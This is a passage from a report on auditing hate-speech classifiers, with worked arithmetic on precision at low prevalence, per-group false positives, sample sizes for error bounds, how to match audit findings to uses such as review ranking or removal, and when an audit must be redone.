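| AI assistance | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
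|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

On these figures, the single suggestion gives better results only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Few hate-speech classifiers reach that precision on ordinary posts. With the arguments, the median decision took 236 seconds instead of 204, and people were no more restrained. When the AI pointed to an overly broad law, more than 80% of participants in both groups chose a severe penalty such as removal.

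AI assistance can also raise people's confidence when it misleads them. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news labelling, found that average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 out of 7 after people saw the AI's answer, and that it rose whether the answer was right or wrong. When the AI was entirely wrong, people's agreement with the reference labels fell from 26% to 18%. The AI's advice may affect confidence more than its explanation does. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was 5.78 with no explanation, and 5.70 and 5.78 with two kinds of explanation.

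It seems safer to give reviewers evidence than answers. In ten fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the AI's verdicts and confidence scores caused over-reliance, but search results and quoted evidence did not. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two best answers helped people when the AI was right and made no meaningful difference on the 76 questions where it was wrong. A moderation queue could therefore show the thread around a post and hide the hate score until the reviewer has decided.

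Telling people about bias directly looks more promising. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to make parole decisions. Their decisions were fairer when they saw an AI's recommendations with displays of its supposed ethnic bias than when they had no AI. But the recommendations were already balanced between groups, and adding the displays improved fairness only marginally. The bias figures were also randomly generated, so the benefit came from a reminder about bias rather than from accurate information.

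In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 70 people without technical training a dashboard of fairness measures for a job-matching system. Most of them identified the most disadvantaged group. But when participants were tested afterwards on what the measures meant, their median score was only 43%, and how well they felt they understood the measures did not match their scores. An audit report for managers should therefore give the error rates for each group and explain in words what they imply.

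### What share of flagged posts are hateful

A low false positive rate can still produce mostly wrong flags, because harmless posts are so much more common than hateful ones. If h is the share of all posts that are hateful,

precision = (recall × h) ÷ (recall × h + false positive rate × (1 − h)).

At the 0.6% rate in the 2016 election pilot, 600 of 100,000 posts would be hateful. A classifier with 60% recall would find 360 of them. With a 1% false positive rate, it would also flag 994 of the 99,400 harmless posts, so only about 27% of the 1,354 flagged posts would be hateful.

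Now suppose 2% of the harmless posts and 10% of the hateful ones name a particular religious group. The classifier has learned the name as a hate indicator and flags 20% of the harmless posts that contain it. Recall stays at 60%, and the false positive rate for all other posts stays at 1%.

| | Harmless posts flagged | Precision, all flags | Precision, flags on posts naming the group |
|---|---|---|---|
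| Without the dependence | 994 | 27% | 64% |
| With the dependence | 1,372 | 21% | 8% |

The overall false positive rate rises only from 1% to 1.4%, a change that a team could easily overlook. But a flagged post that names the group, which was probably hateful before, now has a one in twelve chance of being hateful.

The same classifier also performs differently from place to place. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled random tweets from a single day and found that 0.2% were hateful in Kenya and 1.7% in India. A classifier with 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 11% in Kenya and 51% in India.

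This problem is hard to see on test sets with many hateful texts. *HateDay* reports an average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, of 87.2% for models on HateCheck but only 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of the drop occurs because hateful texts are the majority in HateCheck and rare in the tweets, so random guessing would score about 69% on the first and under 1% on the second. The lower figure is still the one that matters to a platform.

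### How many posts without an error

If a classifier makes no errors on n harmless posts, the highest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

| Harmless posts tested, no errors | The true false positive rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error in 300 posts raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. Checking 20 posts per learned word is therefore a practical first screen that can reveal a bad indicator, but it is too small a sample to show that an indicator is reliable.

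A limit of 1% may still be too high. On a platform where 200,000 harmless posts a day name a group, it allows 2,000 wrong flags a day on those posts.

The formula assumes independent posts drawn at random from the platform, so copies with swapped names don't count. The sample also needs enough posts that name the group in question. In the example above, only about six of 300 random harmless posts would name the religious group. A classifier that wrongly flags 20% of such posts would still get all six right about a quarter of the time. Each important group therefore needs its own sample of 300 harmless posts that name it.

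### Matching the findings to the use

| Finding | Estimating how much hate there is | Ranking posts for human review | Automatic removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags harmless posts for naming a group | Unsafe for trends unless people label a sample from each period | Usable, but wastes reviewers' time | Not acceptable |
| Misses attacks on one group | Underestimates hate against that group | Needs another route, such as user reports | Leaves that group unprotected |
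| No bad indicators found | Still needs labelled samples | Reasonable, with regular checks | Not sufficient without measured error rates |

**Estimating prevalence.** A researcher can tolerate errors whose rates are known and stable, and correct for them:

share hateful = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate).

For the classifier that reacts to the group's name, this formula gives (1.73% − 1.38%) ÷ (60% − 1.38%), or the correct 0.6%. If a news story then doubles the share of harmless posts that name the group, while the amount of hate stays the same, the classifier flags 2.11% of all posts. The formula now gives 1.24%, so hate seems to have doubled. The spike that Gao and colleagues found in election week could have arisen this way, and correcting it with error rates from an earlier week would not have helped.

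Tonneau and colleagues found that no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages, and GPT-5.1 did no better. But the scores are still useful for ranking tweets for review, because about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Since 0.29% of tweets were hateful, a reviewer would read about 22 tweets from that top slice for each hateful one, compared with about 345 in a random sample.

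*NaijaHate* (2024) reports that reviewing about 9,200 of the 920,000 daily tweets on Nigerian Twitter would catch 60% of the hate, and reviewing ten times as many would catch only 76%. When a classifier ranks posts for human review, missed attacks can be worse than false positives, because a reviewer can reject a wrong flag but never sees a post with a low score. An audit of such a classifier should therefore focus on whether attacks on each group rank high enough for reviewers to see them.

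**Automatic removal.** Suppose a platform wants 90% of automatic removals to be correct. If 0.6% of posts are hateful and the classifier catches 60% of them, its false positive rate has to be below 0.04%, or one in 2,500 harmless posts. Showing this on harmless posts would take about 7,400 of them with no false positives. Labeling flagged posts is much easier, because a random sample of 29 with no mistakes is enough to show at 95% confidence that precision is above 90%. The platform should repeat this check for posts that name each group, since high overall precision can hide low precision for one group.

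Platforms may already be cautious about removing hate speech automatically. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites a 2024 transparency report in which X stated that, of the posts flagged for hate speech, it handled only 0.25% without human moderators.

### What the audit report should state

An audit report should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests and to recognise when they no longer apply:

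- the exact classifier, its threshold, the bootstrapping round it came from, and the seed list or labelling prompt behind it
- the definition of hate speech and the use that the auditor had in mind
- the scoring method with its settings, and whether it found a planted word
- the number of posts edited for each suspicious word, the average change in score with its interval, and how many verdicts changed
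- false positives and missed attacks for each group as counts, such as "0 of 300", so that readers can work out the uncertainty
- precision on a random sample of flagged posts, with the platform, language and dates
- who judged the words and posts, and where they disagreed
- the groups, dialects and languages that nobody tested
- the events that would require a new audit

An audit can support a claim such as "In June, the classifier flagged none of 300 random harmless posts naming Muslims, so its false positive rate on such posts is probably below 1%," but not one as broad as "the classifier is free of religious bias."

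### When the audit goes out of date

Another round of bootstrapping produces a new classifier, so the team has to rerun the group tests. Comparing attribution scores between rounds is not a substitute, because such scores were a poor way to compare different versions of a model. The team also needs to rerun the tests after a change to the threshold or seed, or an update to the labelling model.

The classifier can go out of date as hateful language changes. A new slur can't appear on a list of indicators if it was not in the training data, and an everyday word can acquire a hateful meaning after the audit. Volunteers continuously update Wiktionary, the source of the lexicon that Liartis and colleagues built, so an auditor could check it every few months for new derogatory senses and test the classifier on posts that use them.

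The targets of hate change as well. Across the 12 languages and countries in *HateDay*, detection was better where the groups covered by existing datasets matched those that people attacked on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with performance. If a war or an election leads people to attack a new group, the team should test the classifier on that group straight away.

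Routine monitoring can catch some of these changes, depending on which posts are sampled. Labelling 200 random flagged posts a month estimates a precision of 27% to within about six points, so it could easily miss the fall to 21% in the example above. Precision fell much further among flagged posts that named the religious group, from 64% to 8%, so the number of hateful posts in a sample of 20 of them would drop from about 13 to about 2.
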